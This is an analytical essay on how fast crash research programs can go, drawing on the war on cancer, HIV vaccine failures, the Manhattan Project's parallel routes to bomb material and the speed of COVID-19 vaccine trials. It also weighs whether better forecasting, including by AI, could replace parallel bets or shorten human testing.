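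### The campaign against cancer

In January 1971, President Richard Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to find a cure for cancer, and compared the task to splitting the atom and landing on the moon. That December he signed the National Cancer Act, which greatly expanded federal cancer research. Some campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976, the country's bicentennial.

The engineers who planned the moon landings already understood gravity, but in 1971 nobody knew that most cancers grow from damage to the body's own genes. Many scientists suspected viruses, and the government was already funding a large search for them. In 1976 a group led by Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus showed that the cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus was a copy of a normal chicken gene. Drug developers needed another 25 years to bring out imatinib, a very effective drug that blocks the product of one faulty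 gene in a type of leukemia. Most cancers have more than one such fault, and few have proved as easy to treat.

The campaign paid for cancer centers, trials and the training of a generation of researchers. The hunt for cancer viruses found few that cause cancer in people, but it produced laboratory methods that helped scientists identify HIV. The US death rate from cancer is now about a third below its 1991 peak, according to the American Cancer Society, and about 70 percent of patients survive at least five years, up from half in the mid-1970s. Much of this progress came from less smoking and earlier detection. There is still no general cure, and CIDRAP's *RNA vaccine funding cuts threaten decades of scientific progress* notes that Americans receive more than 2 million new cancer diagnoses a year.

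### Missing knowledge or missing data?

Research on both HIV and cancer lacked necessary discoveries that funding could not produce on a schedule. These two cases, penicillin and the COVID-19 vaccines are too few to show how often missing discoveries hold back a crash program. Still, a government that copied Operation Warp Speed for Alzheimer's disease might well fail sooner and at greater expense.

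This dependence on earlier discoveries limits what crash programs can do, but it may make intelligence more valuable. The crash programs that succeed are usually those with little basic thinking left to do, so they make thinking look unimportant. Better trials and bigger factories would not have produced an HIV vaccine in 1986. If most unsolved diseases are more like HIV than like COVID-19, an AI that could work out what is missing would be far more useful than the two days of vaccine design suggest.

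Teslo's argument about clinical trials suggests that scientists often lack data from people, which they can't get by reasoning. POZ reports that dozens of HIV vaccines looked promising in laboratories and animals and then failed in human trials. Researchers learned something from each failure, but only after thousands of volunteers had taken part and enough of them had caught the virus.

Experts have not always predicted these results well. In 2004, 22 prominent researchers argued in *Science* against running the trial that later showed 31 percent protection. The failed trial in South Africa makes their doubts look more reasonable but does not settle the matter, because it used a modified vaccine against a different strain of the virus.

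The reply is strong for HIV but weaker for basic discoveries. Bishop and Varmus's group found its answer by studying birds, and Karikó and Weissman did not need a large human trial to learn how to hide RNA from the immune system. Smarter scientists might have made either discovery years earlier, but they would still have needed good laboratories, so neither case is much evidence that intelligence alone would have been enough.

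Better ideas can also reduce the amount of human data researchers need at each step. The trial of the first shot in the new HIV vaccine series gave a clear answer with 36 vaccinated people, because its designers knew which immune cells to look for. But it tested only one step, and researchers will eventually have to test whether the whole series prevents infection.

A fairer test of prediction would give forecasters, human or AI, only the data available before each large HIV vaccine trial and ask them to predict the result. If they could distinguish the vaccine that showed 31 percent efficacy from those that failed completely, better reasoning could have saved some of those years. There have been only a handful of such trials, so the test would also need to include vaccines for other diseases. An AI trained on later papers might already know the results.

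### Building the stock in advance

Governments can try to build up the knowledge a crash program needs before an emergency. One plan is to choose a representative virus from each of the roughly two dozen families known to infect people, develop a vaccine against it, and adapt the design when a related virus appears. *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* gives the example of Zika, for which earlier work on yellow fever, dengue and other related viruses sped up emergency vaccine development. Corbett and colleagues regard their COVID-19 vaccine as a demonstration of the same approach. In effect, MERS researchers had already done several experiments that the COVID-19 program would otherwise have had to wait for.

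The plan works only if the new virus behaves enough like its relative, and a useful prototype may never become a product. MERS still has no licensed vaccine. *A stabilized MERS-CoV spike ferritin nanoparticle vaccine elicits robust and protective neutralizing*, published in February 2026, about fourteen years after scientists identified MERS, reports that a new candidate completely stopped vaccinated alpacas from shedding the virus, and recommends it for rapid clinical development.

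The most ambitious target is the 100 Days Mission, which CEPI proposed and the G7 countries backed in 2021. It aims to have a vaccine ready for authorization and initial production within 100 days of recognizing a new pandemic threat. The record is 326 days. Moderna gave its first human dose 66 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. A program that matched that pace would have 34 days left, but the final trials in 2020 took almost four months each. To meet the target, developers would have to do much of the human testing in advance on related vaccines, and regulators would have to accept those results as evidence for the new one.

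Preparation can help a trial start sooner. When Uganda declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, in January 2025, doses of an experimental vaccine were already in the country, and researchers began a trial four days later. The outbreak ended that spring with fewer than 20 cases, too few to show whether the vaccine worked.

American support for this kind of preparation has since fallen. In 2022 NIH awarded about $577 million to nine centers to develop antiviral drugs for future pandemics, according to *A high-throughput response to the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*. On March 24, 2025, Sumit Chanda of Scripps Research, who ran one of the centers, received an email saying that his $67 million grant would end that afternoon. *A Conversation with Sumit Chanda, Antiviral Drug Discovery Scientist* (Walsh, 2025) reports that NIH had halted the whole program.

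That August the health department began winding down 22 messenger RNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. CIDRAP reports that funding cuts have also affected work on RNA vaccines for influenza. In March 2026, Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues warned in *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research* that increased scrutiny of such grants could threaten decades of progress.

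Kiszewski and colleagues reported in 2021 that funding for coronavirus, Ebola and Zika research rose with each outbreak and fell soon afterward. The nine antiviral centers would have cost about 2 percent of what the US government spent buying mRNA vaccines for COVID-19.

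## Could better judgment replace parallel bets?

Even when scientists have made the discoveries a crash program needs, its leaders rarely know which product will work. They can test candidates one after another, test several at once, or try to pick the right one in advance. Testing several at once is fast, but much of the money goes to candidates that fail. If leaders could reliably pick the right one, the same program would cost far less.

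### The odds with several candidates

Suppose each candidate has a chance p of working, and the result for one has no bearing on the others. One candidate fails with probability 1 − p, so all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If six candidates each have a 50 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5^6, or about 98 percent. If each has only a 10 percent chance, which is close to the usual rate for vaccines, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47 percent. A sponsor would need 29 such candidates to reach 95 percent.

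*The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) reports an old rule from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, that extra attempts quickly lose their value after the third or fourth. The rule makes sense when each attempt has a decent chance of success. If each candidate has a 50 percent chance, a fifth adds only 3 percentage points to the chance that at least one succeeds. If each has a 10 percent chance, the fifth still adds almost 7 points, so a sponsor backing long shots has reason to continue.

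The formula gives too high an answer when candidates can all fail for the same reason. All six Operation Warp Speed vaccines targeted the spike protein, so using three platforms protected the program against a bad platform but not a bad target. Suppose there was a 20 percent chance that the spike was a bad target and every vaccine based on it would fail. If each vaccine still had a 50 percent chance overall, the chance of at least one success would be about 80 percent, instead of the 98 percent the formula gives. Adding more spike vaccines could never raise it above 80 percent.

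The problem is worse for a disease like HIV. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that researchers lack some piece of knowledge that every candidate needs, and that each candidate has a 50 percent chance of working if they have it. Each candidate then has a 10 percent chance overall, as before, but six together have only about a 20 percent chance of producing a success, and adding more would hardly help.

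### In turn, together or chosen better

Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommended parallel projects most strongly when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. The last condition often doesn't hold in medicine, because the final trial can cost more than all the earlier work. Developers usually respond by running several candidates through the cheaper early stages and then choosing among them, as BioNTech did when it tested four vaccines in people and took one into its large trial.

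*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) goes back through a worked example about a new fighter plane that Nelson published in 1961. Building and flying a prototype takes 20 months and costs $10 million. The design then has a 40 percent chance of turning out to be easy, in which case finishing it takes another 20 months and $50 million. Otherwise, finishing it takes another 50 months and $100 million. If the Air Force builds several prototypes and at least one is easy, it finishes an easy one.

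The table uses these assumptions, except that the last row adds an imaginary expert whose chosen design has an 80 percent chance of being easy.

| Strategy | Expected cost, $ million | Expected time, months |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90 | 58 |
| Two at once | 88 | 51 |
| Three at once | 91 | 46 |
| Up to three in turn, stopping at an easy one | 80 | 66 |
| One, chosen by the expert | 70 | 46 |

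Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one, because a second prototype costs little compared with being committed to a design that proves hard to develop. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best. Nelson concluded that we should be "wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts." He did not consider building the prototypes one after another, which Scherer points out would be slower but cheaper than any of the parallel plans.

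The expert finishes about as quickly as three parallel prototypes and saves $21 million. This matches the formula, since three designs with a 40 percent chance each have a 78 percent chance of including an easy one. Prediction and parallel spending partly substitute for each other, so having one makes the other less useful. A second prototype saves about seven months and $2 million without the expert, but with the expert it saves about five months and adds $2 million to the cost.

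Even a perfect expert could not finish the plane in less than 40 months, because an easy design still needs 20 months of prototype work and 20 months of development. Medical trials have the same limit, because correctly predicting a trial's result does not make the trial finish sooner.

Testing vaccines one after another can add years. Suppose six vaccines each have a 10 percent chance of working, and each needs a two-year trial. A sponsor that tests them one at a time until one works or all have failed will spend more than nine years on average. Testing all six together takes two years, and so does testing only the one that a perfect forecaster picks. Compared with testing all six together, the forecaster saves the cost of up to five trials but no time.

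Better judgment would therefore do more for ordinary medicine than for a crash program. A government in an emergency can pay to test every plausible candidate at once, so it would save little time by knowing the winner in advance. A company that can afford only one large trial at a time could save years by testing the right candidate first. The crash programs thus make judgment look less valuable than it usually is.

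But a forecaster who only chooses among existing candidates cannot make any of them work. In the example with six long shots, there is a 53 percent chance that all six fail, and in that case perfect prediction would only reveal the failure sooner. Improving those odds requires designing a better vaccine, which takes a different skill from picking winners.

Scherer's calculations suggest that raising the odds of success helps most when they are very low. In one example, each experiment has a 1 percent chance of success, much like early animal tests of possible drugs. The most profitable plan for running all experiments at once uses 108 of them. After research costs, it keeps about 32 percent of the benefits that an immediate, free success would bring. If each experiment had a 20 percent chance, the best plan would keep 93 percent, and most of that improvement comes from raising the chance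 from 1 to 5 percent. Modest improvements in choosing molecules could be worth a lot at this stage, before human trials begin.

A mixture of the two schedules is often best. In the same example, spreading the experiments over two years is much more profitable than running them all in the first, because an early success makes the rest unnecessary, though the average wait grows from 1 year to 1.42 years. Scherer finds that the more a success is worth each year, the more experiments a sponsor should run at once, so an emergency favors parallel work.

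### Several routes to the atomic bomb

The atomic bomb project is the standard historical example of parallel development, and it also tested the judgment of some very good physicists. A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium and is extremely hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium had to be made in a nuclear reactor, and nobody had built one.

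In the spring of 1942, scientists were working on five routes to material for an atomic bomb. Three would separate uranium by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges, pushing the gas through a barrier full of microscopic holes (gaseous diffusion), or sorting its atoms with giant magnets (the electromagnetic method). The other two were reactors, one built with graphite and one with heavy water. Planners expected each route to cost about $100 million. James Conant, who helped run the wartime research agency, argued for continuing with all five. In a letter that Lenfle quotes, he warned Vannevar Bush that dropping some might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously."

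The experts' favorite kept changing. In December 1941 they thought gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge were the best methods, according to Scherer. By the fall of 1942 the electromagnetic method had become the favorite, and a committee considered funding it alone until Conant objected, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project 2010* (2010). In mid-November the leaders canceled the centrifuge, because vibration kept breaking its parts, and gave gaseous diffusion a lower priority than the electromagnetic method and the graphite reactor. Within three weeks a review committee ranked gaseous diffusion first and doubted that the electromagnetic method could ever produce enough uranium.

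Experts disagreed even more about plutonium. One was 99 percent confident in the leading production method, while another gave it a 1 percent chance, according to Bayesian Investor's *The Manhattan Project* (2022).

Conant saved the electromagnetic plant by arguing that it would give the earliest results, which he could do without knowing which method would win. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Y-12 electromagnetic separation process wins approval*, a gaseous diffusion plant had to be complete before it could supply enough uranium for a bomb, but electromagnetic units could start producing as soon as workers installed them.

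By the spring of 1944 every route was in trouble. Rust and sediment in the cooling oil had shorted out the magnets of the first electromagnetic units. Nobody could make a good enough barrier for gaseous diffusion. Then the first plutonium from a reactor turned out to split spontaneously five times as often as earlier samples. The planned bomb, which fired one piece of plutonium at another, would have fizzled because the chain reaction would have started too early.

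Two backups rescued the project. A small group at the Los Alamos laboratory had been working on a different bomb, which used explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides, and the laboratory now reorganized around it. The other backup was thermal diffusion, which used heat to separate uranium isotopes. The project's leaders had passed it over in 1942 because they thought it would take too long. In 1944 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, suggested using it to enrich uranium slightly and feeding the product to the other plants. By the spring of 1945 the project was running uranium through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then the electromagnetic plant.

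The costs in the table run to the end of 1945 and come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

| Route | Standing around the end of 1942 | What it delivered | Cost, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | first choice of the review committee | middle stage for the Hiroshima uranium | 512 |
| Electromagnetic | in doubt, kept at Conant's insistence | final stage for the Hiroshima uranium | 478 |
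| Graphite reactors | approved for full-scale production | plutonium for the first test and Nagasaki | 390 |
| Heavy water | backup | no bomb material during the war | 27 |
| Thermal diffusion | outside the project | first stage for the Hiroshima uranium | 16 |
| Centrifuge | canceled | nothing during the war | not listed |

Researching several ideas in laboratories cost much less than building a plant for each one. Most of the Manhattan Project's $1.89 billion went on factories. Figures on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog show that construction made up about 80 percent of spending on the gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic and plutonium plants. Brookings lists only $70 million for research and development and another $74 million for Los Alamos.

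Someone who knew in 1942 how the work would turn out could have built only the plutonium plants and started on the implosion bomb immediately. Skipping the three uranium plants would have saved about $1 billion, more than half the budget. The first bomb test might still have taken place in July 1945, because it used plutonium.

Nobody had good grounds for making that choice, though. In the summer of 1944 plutonium looked close to useless. The project employed several Nobel laureates, and their rankings of the options still reversed within weeks. A cleverer committee would have had the same trouble, because researchers could not measure how reactor-made plutonium behaved until a reactor had made some.

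Thermal diffusion is better evidence for the value of judgment. Bush and Conant had reports on it in the summer of 1942, and Oppenheimer's suggestion required no new discovery. The leaders had been asking which method was best, so for two years they missed that a weak method could help the stronger ones. The plant cost less than 1 percent of the total budget. Clearer thinking might have brought thermal diffusion into the project much earlier.

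Judging the centrifuge was also difficult. Canceling it was probably right for a project in a hurry, but Scherer notes that poorer countries later came to prefer the method. A program that funds rival teams also has to be willing to disappoint some of them. The Nuclear Museum describes ending the centrifuge work as a long and bitter process, although Conant had called the centrifuge the "weakest horse."

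Wartime radar needed fewer parallel bets because the basic physics was already well known. The government concentrated development in one large laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Gross and Sampat conclude that the choice between one approach and many should depend on how uncertain the solution is. Radar was also a system whose parts had to work together, which was another reason to keep the work in one place. Still, radar shows that enough existing knowledge can replace much duplication.

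### Paying for a factory before the results

Most of the bomb project's money went into plants that might have turned out useless, and vaccine makers face the same kind of decision. Let p be the chance that the product succeeds, m the number of months that early construction saves, V the value of each month and L the money lost if the product fails. It is worth building early if:

p × m × V > (1 − p) × L

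The $200 million factory from the earlier example is useless for anything else and brings production forward by 18 months. If the product has a 50 percent chance of success and each month is worth $50 million, the expected gain is $450 million and the expected loss is $100 million, so the factory is worth building. If the chance is one in fifteen, the expected gain falls to $60 million and the expected loss rises to $187 million, so it is better to wait. But if a pandemic makes each month worth $1 billion, the expected gain is $1.2 billion even at one in fifteen.

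A month has to be worth at least this much to justify building early:

| Chance of success | Break-even value of a month, $ million |
|---|---|
| One in fifteen | 156 |
| 50 percent | 11 |
| 90 percent | 1.2 |

If a forecaster could honestly raise the estimate from 50 to 90 percent, it would therefore be worthwhile to build factories early for many ordinary drugs, not just in emergencies. If the company could resell the factory for half its cost, all the break-even values would fall by half.

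A company looks at its own profits, which may be much smaller than the public benefit. If the company with the 50 percent chance earned only $5 million from each month saved, its expected gain of $45 million would be less than its expected loss of $100 million. It would wait, even though the public would gain from an early start.

The government could pay for the factory, or it could make an advance purchase, which is a promise to buy the product if it succeeds. In this example, an order that adds $110 million to the company's profit after a success would be just enough to persuade it to build the factory.

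A company that privately thought its product had a 10 percent chance would refuse the same offer, because its expected gain would be $20 million and its expected loss $180 million. An advance purchase therefore uses what the company knows about its own product. When the government pays for the factory up front, it has to rely more on its own judgment. But an advance purchase does not help a company that has no money to build with, and an overconfident company may still accept it. Pfizer could afford to take an order that paid only for authorized doses, while Moderna needed money as it went along.

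When there are several candidates, the value of each extra factory depends on how much one success can supply. If one factory could serve everybody, the others would only be insurance against failure. In early 2021 no single company could make enough vaccine, so a second success was useful even if the first vaccine worked. Scherer also finds that the case for parallel work is stronger when additional successes have value.

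Deciding how much capacity to build is still partly guesswork. Gross and Sampat argue in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* that spending too much in a crisis usually does less harm than spending too little, so officials should err toward spending more. They add that existing economic models do not settle how much capacity a government should build at risk, or for how many products. Their argument is persuasive for a pandemic, in which a month's delay can be enormously expensive, but much weaker for a product that is unlikely to work against an ordinary disease.

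### What a good forecaster would have to show

Six independent candidates with a 50 percent chance each have a 98 percent chance of producing at least one success. Three candidates with a 75 percent chance each would do equally well, and so would two with an 87.5 percent chance. A forecaster who could identify candidates with a 75 percent chance could therefore halve the number needed without lowering the overall chance of success. Replacing all six with one would require a pick that is right 98 percent of the time.

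That kind of accuracy is very hard to prove. To be reasonably sure that a forecaster's picks fail less than 2 percent of the time, a sponsor would need to see about 150 of them succeed in a row. There are too few emergency vaccines to provide that record, so the evidence would have to come from ordinary trials, and people would have to decide how far to trust it in a new epidemic. Showing that picks succeed 75 percent of the time instead of 50 would take far fewer trials.

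The forecasts should compare rival products for the same disease, since those are the bets a sponsor hopes to drop. A forecaster could get a good record across diseases just by knowing that some are harder to treat than others. Sponsors would have to test some of the products the forecaster rejected to find out how many good ones were among them. The forecaster should also estimate the chance that all the candidates fail together, because a program that drops its backups depends heavily on that number.

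To help separate Amodei's expectations from Teslo's, researchers could record one set of forecasts before any human trial and another after phase 1, then compare both with the final results. If human or AI forecasters could reliably identify successful candidates from laboratory and animal data alone, sponsors could drop many others before testing them in people. If the forecasts became useful only after phase 1, sponsors would still have to run early trials in parallel, and better judgment would mainly save them the cost of large trials.

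## How short can human testing be?

Even a trial whose result everyone expects has to last until enough participants have had the outcome it measures. How long that takes depends on how common the outcome is, how many people take part and how well the product works.

### How the COVID-19 vaccine trials worked

The large Pfizer/BioNTech and Moderna trials were event-driven, which means that researchers planned to analyze the results after a set number of confirmed Covid-19 cases rather than on a set date. Half the volunteers, chosen at random, received the vaccine and the other half received a placebo, and no volunteer knew which they had received. Volunteers who developed symptoms took a test, and researchers counted the confirmed cases in each group.

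Moderna planned its final analysis for 151 cases, with early looks at 53 and 106, according to the FDA (2020). Pfizer and BioNTech planned theirs for 164, with early looks at 62, 92 and 120, according to the FDA's *Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine VRBPAC Briefing Document*. Declaring success at an early look required meeting a stricter standard, because each extra look raises the chance of getting a good result by luck. At an early look, Pfizer had to show a probability above 99.5 percent that the vaccine's true efficacy was over 30 percent, while at the final analysis the threshold was 98.6 percent.

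| | Pfizer/BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 43,448 | 30,351 |
| Time between doses | 21 days | 28 days |
| Cases counted from | 7 days after second dose | 14 days after second dose |
| Cases planned for final analysis | 164 | 151 |
| Final cases, vaccine group | 8 | 11 |
| Final cases, placebo group | 162 | 185 |
| Efficacy | 95.0% | 94.1% |
| 95% range of uncertainty | 90.3–97.6% | 89.3–96.8% |

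Efficacy is the percentage by which the vaccine reduces the rate of disease. Because the two groups in each trial were almost the same size, it is roughly one minus the ratio of the case counts, or 1 − 8/162 for Pfizer. The small difference between the two vaccines doesn't show that one works better, since the ranges overlap and the trials defined a case differently. Both vaccines easily passed the FDA's minimum, an efficacy of at least 50 percent, with the lower end of the range above 30 percent.

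Moderna's first interim analysis came later than planned and used data through November 7, when the trial already had 95 cases, 5 of them in the vaccine group. By November 21 the total had reached 196, so the trial had collected more cases in two weeks than in the previous three months. The virus was spreading quickly by then, and more volunteers had passed the point after which their infections counted.

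The FDA also wanted participants to have a median of at least two months of follow-up after their last dose. At Moderna's first interim analysis, the median was only seven weeks. The company applied for authorization on November 30 and a week later sent data with a median of nine weeks. Moderna had therefore shown that its vaccine worked before it met the safety requirement.

### Why a better vaccine needs fewer cases

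Suppose a trial has 15,000 people in each group, the vaccine is 90 percent effective, and the final analysis requires 151 cases. If 0.2 percent of unvaccinated people fall ill each month, the placebo group will have 30 cases a month and the vaccine group 3. At 33 cases a month, the trial needs about 4.6 months to reach 151. If the monthly risk is 0.6 percent, it collects 99 cases a month and needs only about 1.5 months. In general:

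months = cases required ÷ (people per group × monthly risk × (2 − efficacy))

The count starts only after participants have had both doses and the vaccine has had time to work. The higher risk is realistic for the second half of 2020, when Pfizer's placebo group had 162 cases in 2,222 person-years of observation, or about 0.6 percent a month.

A trial of a better vaccine takes longer to reach a fixed number of cases, because the vaccine prevents more of them. At a monthly risk of 0.2 percent, a trial of a vaccine with 50 percent efficacy would reach 151 cases in 3.4 months, compared with 4.6 months for the better vaccine. But researchers need far fewer cases to show that the better vaccine works.

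With equal groups and an efficacy of E, the chance that any given case comes from the vaccine group is:

(1 − E) ÷ (2 − E)

When the vaccine and placebo groups are the same size, the chance that a given case is in the vaccine group is 41 percent for a vaccine with 30 percent efficacy and 9 percent for one with 90 percent efficacy. In a trial with 19 cases, the chance of 3 or fewer being in the vaccine group is less than 2 percent for the weak vaccine and 91 percent for the good one. Nineteen cases are therefore usually enough to tell them apart.

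The table shows roughly how many cases a trial needs for a 90 percent chance of demonstrating that efficacy is above 30 percent. It assumes 15,000 people per group, a single analysis and a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly passing a vaccine whose efficacy is only 30 percent.

| True efficacy | Cases needed | Months at 0.2% monthly risk | Months at 0.6% monthly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 8.9 | 3.0 |
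| 60% | 150 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 75% | 50 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 20 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Moderna's target of 151 cases is about right for testing a vaccine with 60 percent efficacy. Companies had to plan for a mediocre vaccine because they did not know how well theirs would work. Early looks at the data let them stop waiting for more cases if it turned out better.

Amodei is therefore right that a large effect saves time. At the lower risk, raising efficacy from 60 to 90 percent cuts the wait for cases from more than three months to less than three weeks. But a trial that stops at 20 cases leaves a lot unknown. If 2 of them were in the vaccine group, the estimated efficacy would be 89 percent, with a range of about 54 to 99 percent.

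A small number of cases also makes it hard to tell how well a vaccine protects the people most at risk. Even with 196 cases in Moderna's trial, the vaccine's estimated efficacy for people aged 65 and over was 86 percent, with a range from 61 to 96 percent. Pfizer's trial had only five cases among people aged 75 and over. All five were in the placebo group, but five cases were too few to rule out the possibility that the vaccine didn't work at that age.

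### Could approval have taken two months?

Amodei probably counts his two months for approving a COVID-19 vaccine from Moderna's first human dose, because the nine months he gives for the actual approval start there. The FDA would then have authorized the vaccine in mid-May 2020. If he counted from the release of the virus's sequence, the two months would have ended before the first volunteer received a dose.

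A two-month program would have had to drop, shorten or replace at least some of these steps:

| Step | Minimum time as done in 2020 | What it protects against | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the dose | about 6 weeks | a dose too weak to work or too strong to tolerate | a dose borrowed from a similar vaccine |
| Interval between doses | 3 or 4 weeks | weak or short-lived protection | a single dose |
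| Accumulating cases | days to months | a vaccine that does not work | deliberate infection or an antibody surrogate |
| Safety follow-up | median of 2 months after the last dose | delayed side effects and fading protection | monitoring after release |

The six weeks for finding the dose include four weeks between Moderna's two injections and two more for an antibody response. The first trial compared doses of 25, 100 and 250 micrograms in groups of about 15 people. According to *Perspectives on RNA Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19*, nobody developed a fever after the first injection, but 40 percent of the 100-microgram group and 57 percent of the 250-microgram group had fever-like symptoms after the second. Researchers would have missed these reactions if they had stopped monitoring people after one injection.

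Pfizer and BioNTech's early American trial compared two vaccines at several doses. Each group had 12 people on the vaccine and 3 on placebo, and younger adults went first. The dose the companies chose produced less than half as much neutralizing antibody in older volunteers as in younger ones, though still more than the average in people who had recovered from COVID-19. A company that skipped this work and guessed a high dose would have taken a serious risk that the 30,000 people waiting to receive it would tolerate it poorly.

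Dropping the second dose would have saved three or four weeks. Between the first and second doses of Pfizer's vaccine, there were 39 cases in the vaccine group and 82 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 52 percent. The confidence interval was 29.5 to 68.4 percent, so its lower end fell just short of the FDA's minimum. The 52 percent figure probably understates one dose's efficacy, because it includes cases from the first days after the injection, before protection had developed. But the trial was not designed to test a single dose, and nobody would have known how long the protection lasted.

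The safety follow-up is the hardest step to fit into two months. In *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, FDA vaccine officials Krause and Gruber (2020) explained that side effects plausibly caused by a vaccine generally start within six weeks, so two months gives doctors time to notice and study them. Doctors can also see whether protection collapses once the first burst of antibodies fades, which was a worry because natural immunity to other coronaviruses is short-lived.

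Their requirement was already a compromise between speed and the six months usually required for a full license. The trials of one shingles vaccine had followed people for a median of more than three years. The World Health Organization had proposed three months of efficacy data for its emergency listing.

Longer follow-up mostly helps researchers find late side effects, but to find rare ones they need to test more people. If a side effect affects one person in 10,000, a group of 19,000 vaccinated people has about an 85 percent chance of including at least one case. If it affects one in 100,000, the chance is only 17 percent, however long the researchers wait. Even if a case does appear, researchers may mistake it for a coincidence.

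Moderna could have kept all these safeguards and still finished sooner. Six weeks to find the dose, four weeks between injections in the large trial and two months of follow-up add up to about 131 days. The cases can accumulate during the follow-up. If enrollment took eight weeks, the typical volunteer would join after four, which adds 28 days. Adding the 18 days that passed between the final result and authorization brings the total to 177 days, compared with the actual 277.

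This schedule is optimistic because it assumes that the large trial starts as soon as the first volunteers' antibody results arrive, with the doses, clinics and money ready, and that the phase 2 trial runs alongside it. Moderna took 133 days to go from its first human dose to phase 3, so most of the time that could have been saved was in that period.

To finish in 60 days, Moderna would have had to give all 30,000 people their first injection on day 1. They would have received the second on day 29, and cases would have counted from about day 43. In the remaining 18 days or so, a vaccine with 90 percent efficacy would have produced about 20 cases at the lower risk and 59 at the higher. Either number would probably have been enough to show that the vaccine worked.

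But the 15,000 people in the vaccine group would have taken a new product at a dose nobody had tried, and researchers would have watched them for only about a month after the second injection. Enrollment would have been another obstacle, because signing up 30,000 volunteers at Pfizer's rate of 400 a day would have taken 75 days. The regulator would also have had no time to review the results.

The two-month claim is therefore wrong if it means that trials could have produced the same evidence in less time, but it could be right if it means that less evidence would have been enough. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My vaccine crackpottery*, argues for speed by pointing out that 10,000 people were dying of COVID-19 every day. He also describes the objection that more Americans might have refused a vaccine rushed out in a month or two, when polls found that between 16 and 40 percent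 already planned to refuse it. Krause and Gruber likewise thought that cutting the follow-up could destroy the credibility of any authorization. Nobody knows how many more people would have refused.

The number of lives saved would also have depended on supply. In mid-May 2020, Moderna had only just signed its agreement with Lonza to make the vaccine on a large scale. An authorization that month would have protected few people until factories could make enough doses, so for faster trials to help much, spending on production would have had to start even earlier.

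With hindsight, the short follow-up predicted fairly accurately how well protection would last over the next few months. *Long-term safety and effectiveness of mRNA-1273 vaccine in adults* reports that Moderna's vaccine still had an efficacy of 93.2 percent after a median of 5.3 months. This does not show that one month would have been safe, because the officials who set the rule could not know how the vaccines would turn out.

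### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In a human challenge trial, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately expose them to the germ. They do not have to wait for people to catch it in daily life, so they need far fewer participants. If half of unvaccinated volunteers became infected and the vaccine prevented 90 percent of infections, 35 people in each group would produce about 19 cases. An ordinary trial might have to enroll 30,000 people to get that many cases.

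In March 2020, Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed human challenge trials for COVID-19, in which volunteers would be deliberately exposed to the virus. They argued that young, healthy adults faced a low risk of dying and could give informed consent, much as living kidney donors accept a risk to help someone else. Some volunteers would probably have caught the virus anyway, and in the trial they would have excellent medical care. Tens of thousands of people later registered their interest with 1Day Sooner, a group that campaigned for the trials.

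Opponents pointed out that doctors had no reliable treatment for a volunteer who became seriously ill, and that nobody knew the infection's long-term effects. A vaccine that protects a healthy 25-year-old may fail in an 80-year-old, who needs it more. Testing seventy volunteers would also reveal almost nothing about uncommon side effects, so a company would still have to vaccinate and monitor thousands of people. The supporters accepted this and also wanted a larger safety study.

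Britain ran the first COVID-19 challenge study. The government announced funding in October 2020, but the team still had to produce a suitable batch of virus, prepare isolation rooms and obtain ethical approval. The first volunteers received the virus in March 2021, three months after Britain had authorized its first vaccine.

Researchers put a tiny dose of virus into the noses of 36 unvaccinated people aged 18 to 29 with no known previous infection. Two turned out to have antibodies already. Eighteen of the other 34 became infected. Their viral levels rose within about two days and peaked around day five. None became seriously ill, but many lost some of their sense of smell, and a few had not fully recovered it six months later.

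The study showed that researchers could infect volunteers in a controlled way without making them seriously ill, but it did not test a vaccine. Its long preparation also weakens the claim that challenge trials would have produced a vaccine much sooner in 2020. Even if the virus and the rooms were ready on the first day, a challenge trial on Moderna's schedule would take about two months, with about six weeks before exposure and another two in quarantine.

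Challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers, would have saved little time during the worst months of the pandemic. At a monthly risk of 0.6 percent, an ordinary trial of 30,000 people collects 20 cases in about six days. Challenge trials are more useful when a disease is rare or appears in short, unpredictable outbreaks. They could also help researchers compare several vaccines before choosing one for a large trial. They are hardest to justify for diseases like Ebola, which often kill, even though there may be too few natural infections to test a vaccine in an ordinary trial.

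### Making large trials simple

Britain's RECOVERY trial, which tested treatments for people already in the hospital with COVID-19, saved time in a different way. Its designers at Oxford removed most of what makes a large trial slow. Doctors enrolled patients through a short online form, which randomly assigned each patient to usual care alone or with one of several drugs. The main outcome was whether the patient had died within 28 days, which researchers could check in health records. Hospital staff ran the trial as part of their normal work.

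The first patient joined on March 19, 2020. By June the trial had enrolled more than 11,000 patients at about 175 hospitals. On June 16, after 89 days, the investigators announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades, reduced deaths.

| Patients when they joined | Died within 28 days, usual care | Died within 28 days, dexamethasone |
|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 41.4% | 29.3% |
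| On oxygen without a ventilator | 26.2% | 23.3% |
| Not on oxygen | 14.0% | 17.8% |
| All | 25.7% | 22.9% |

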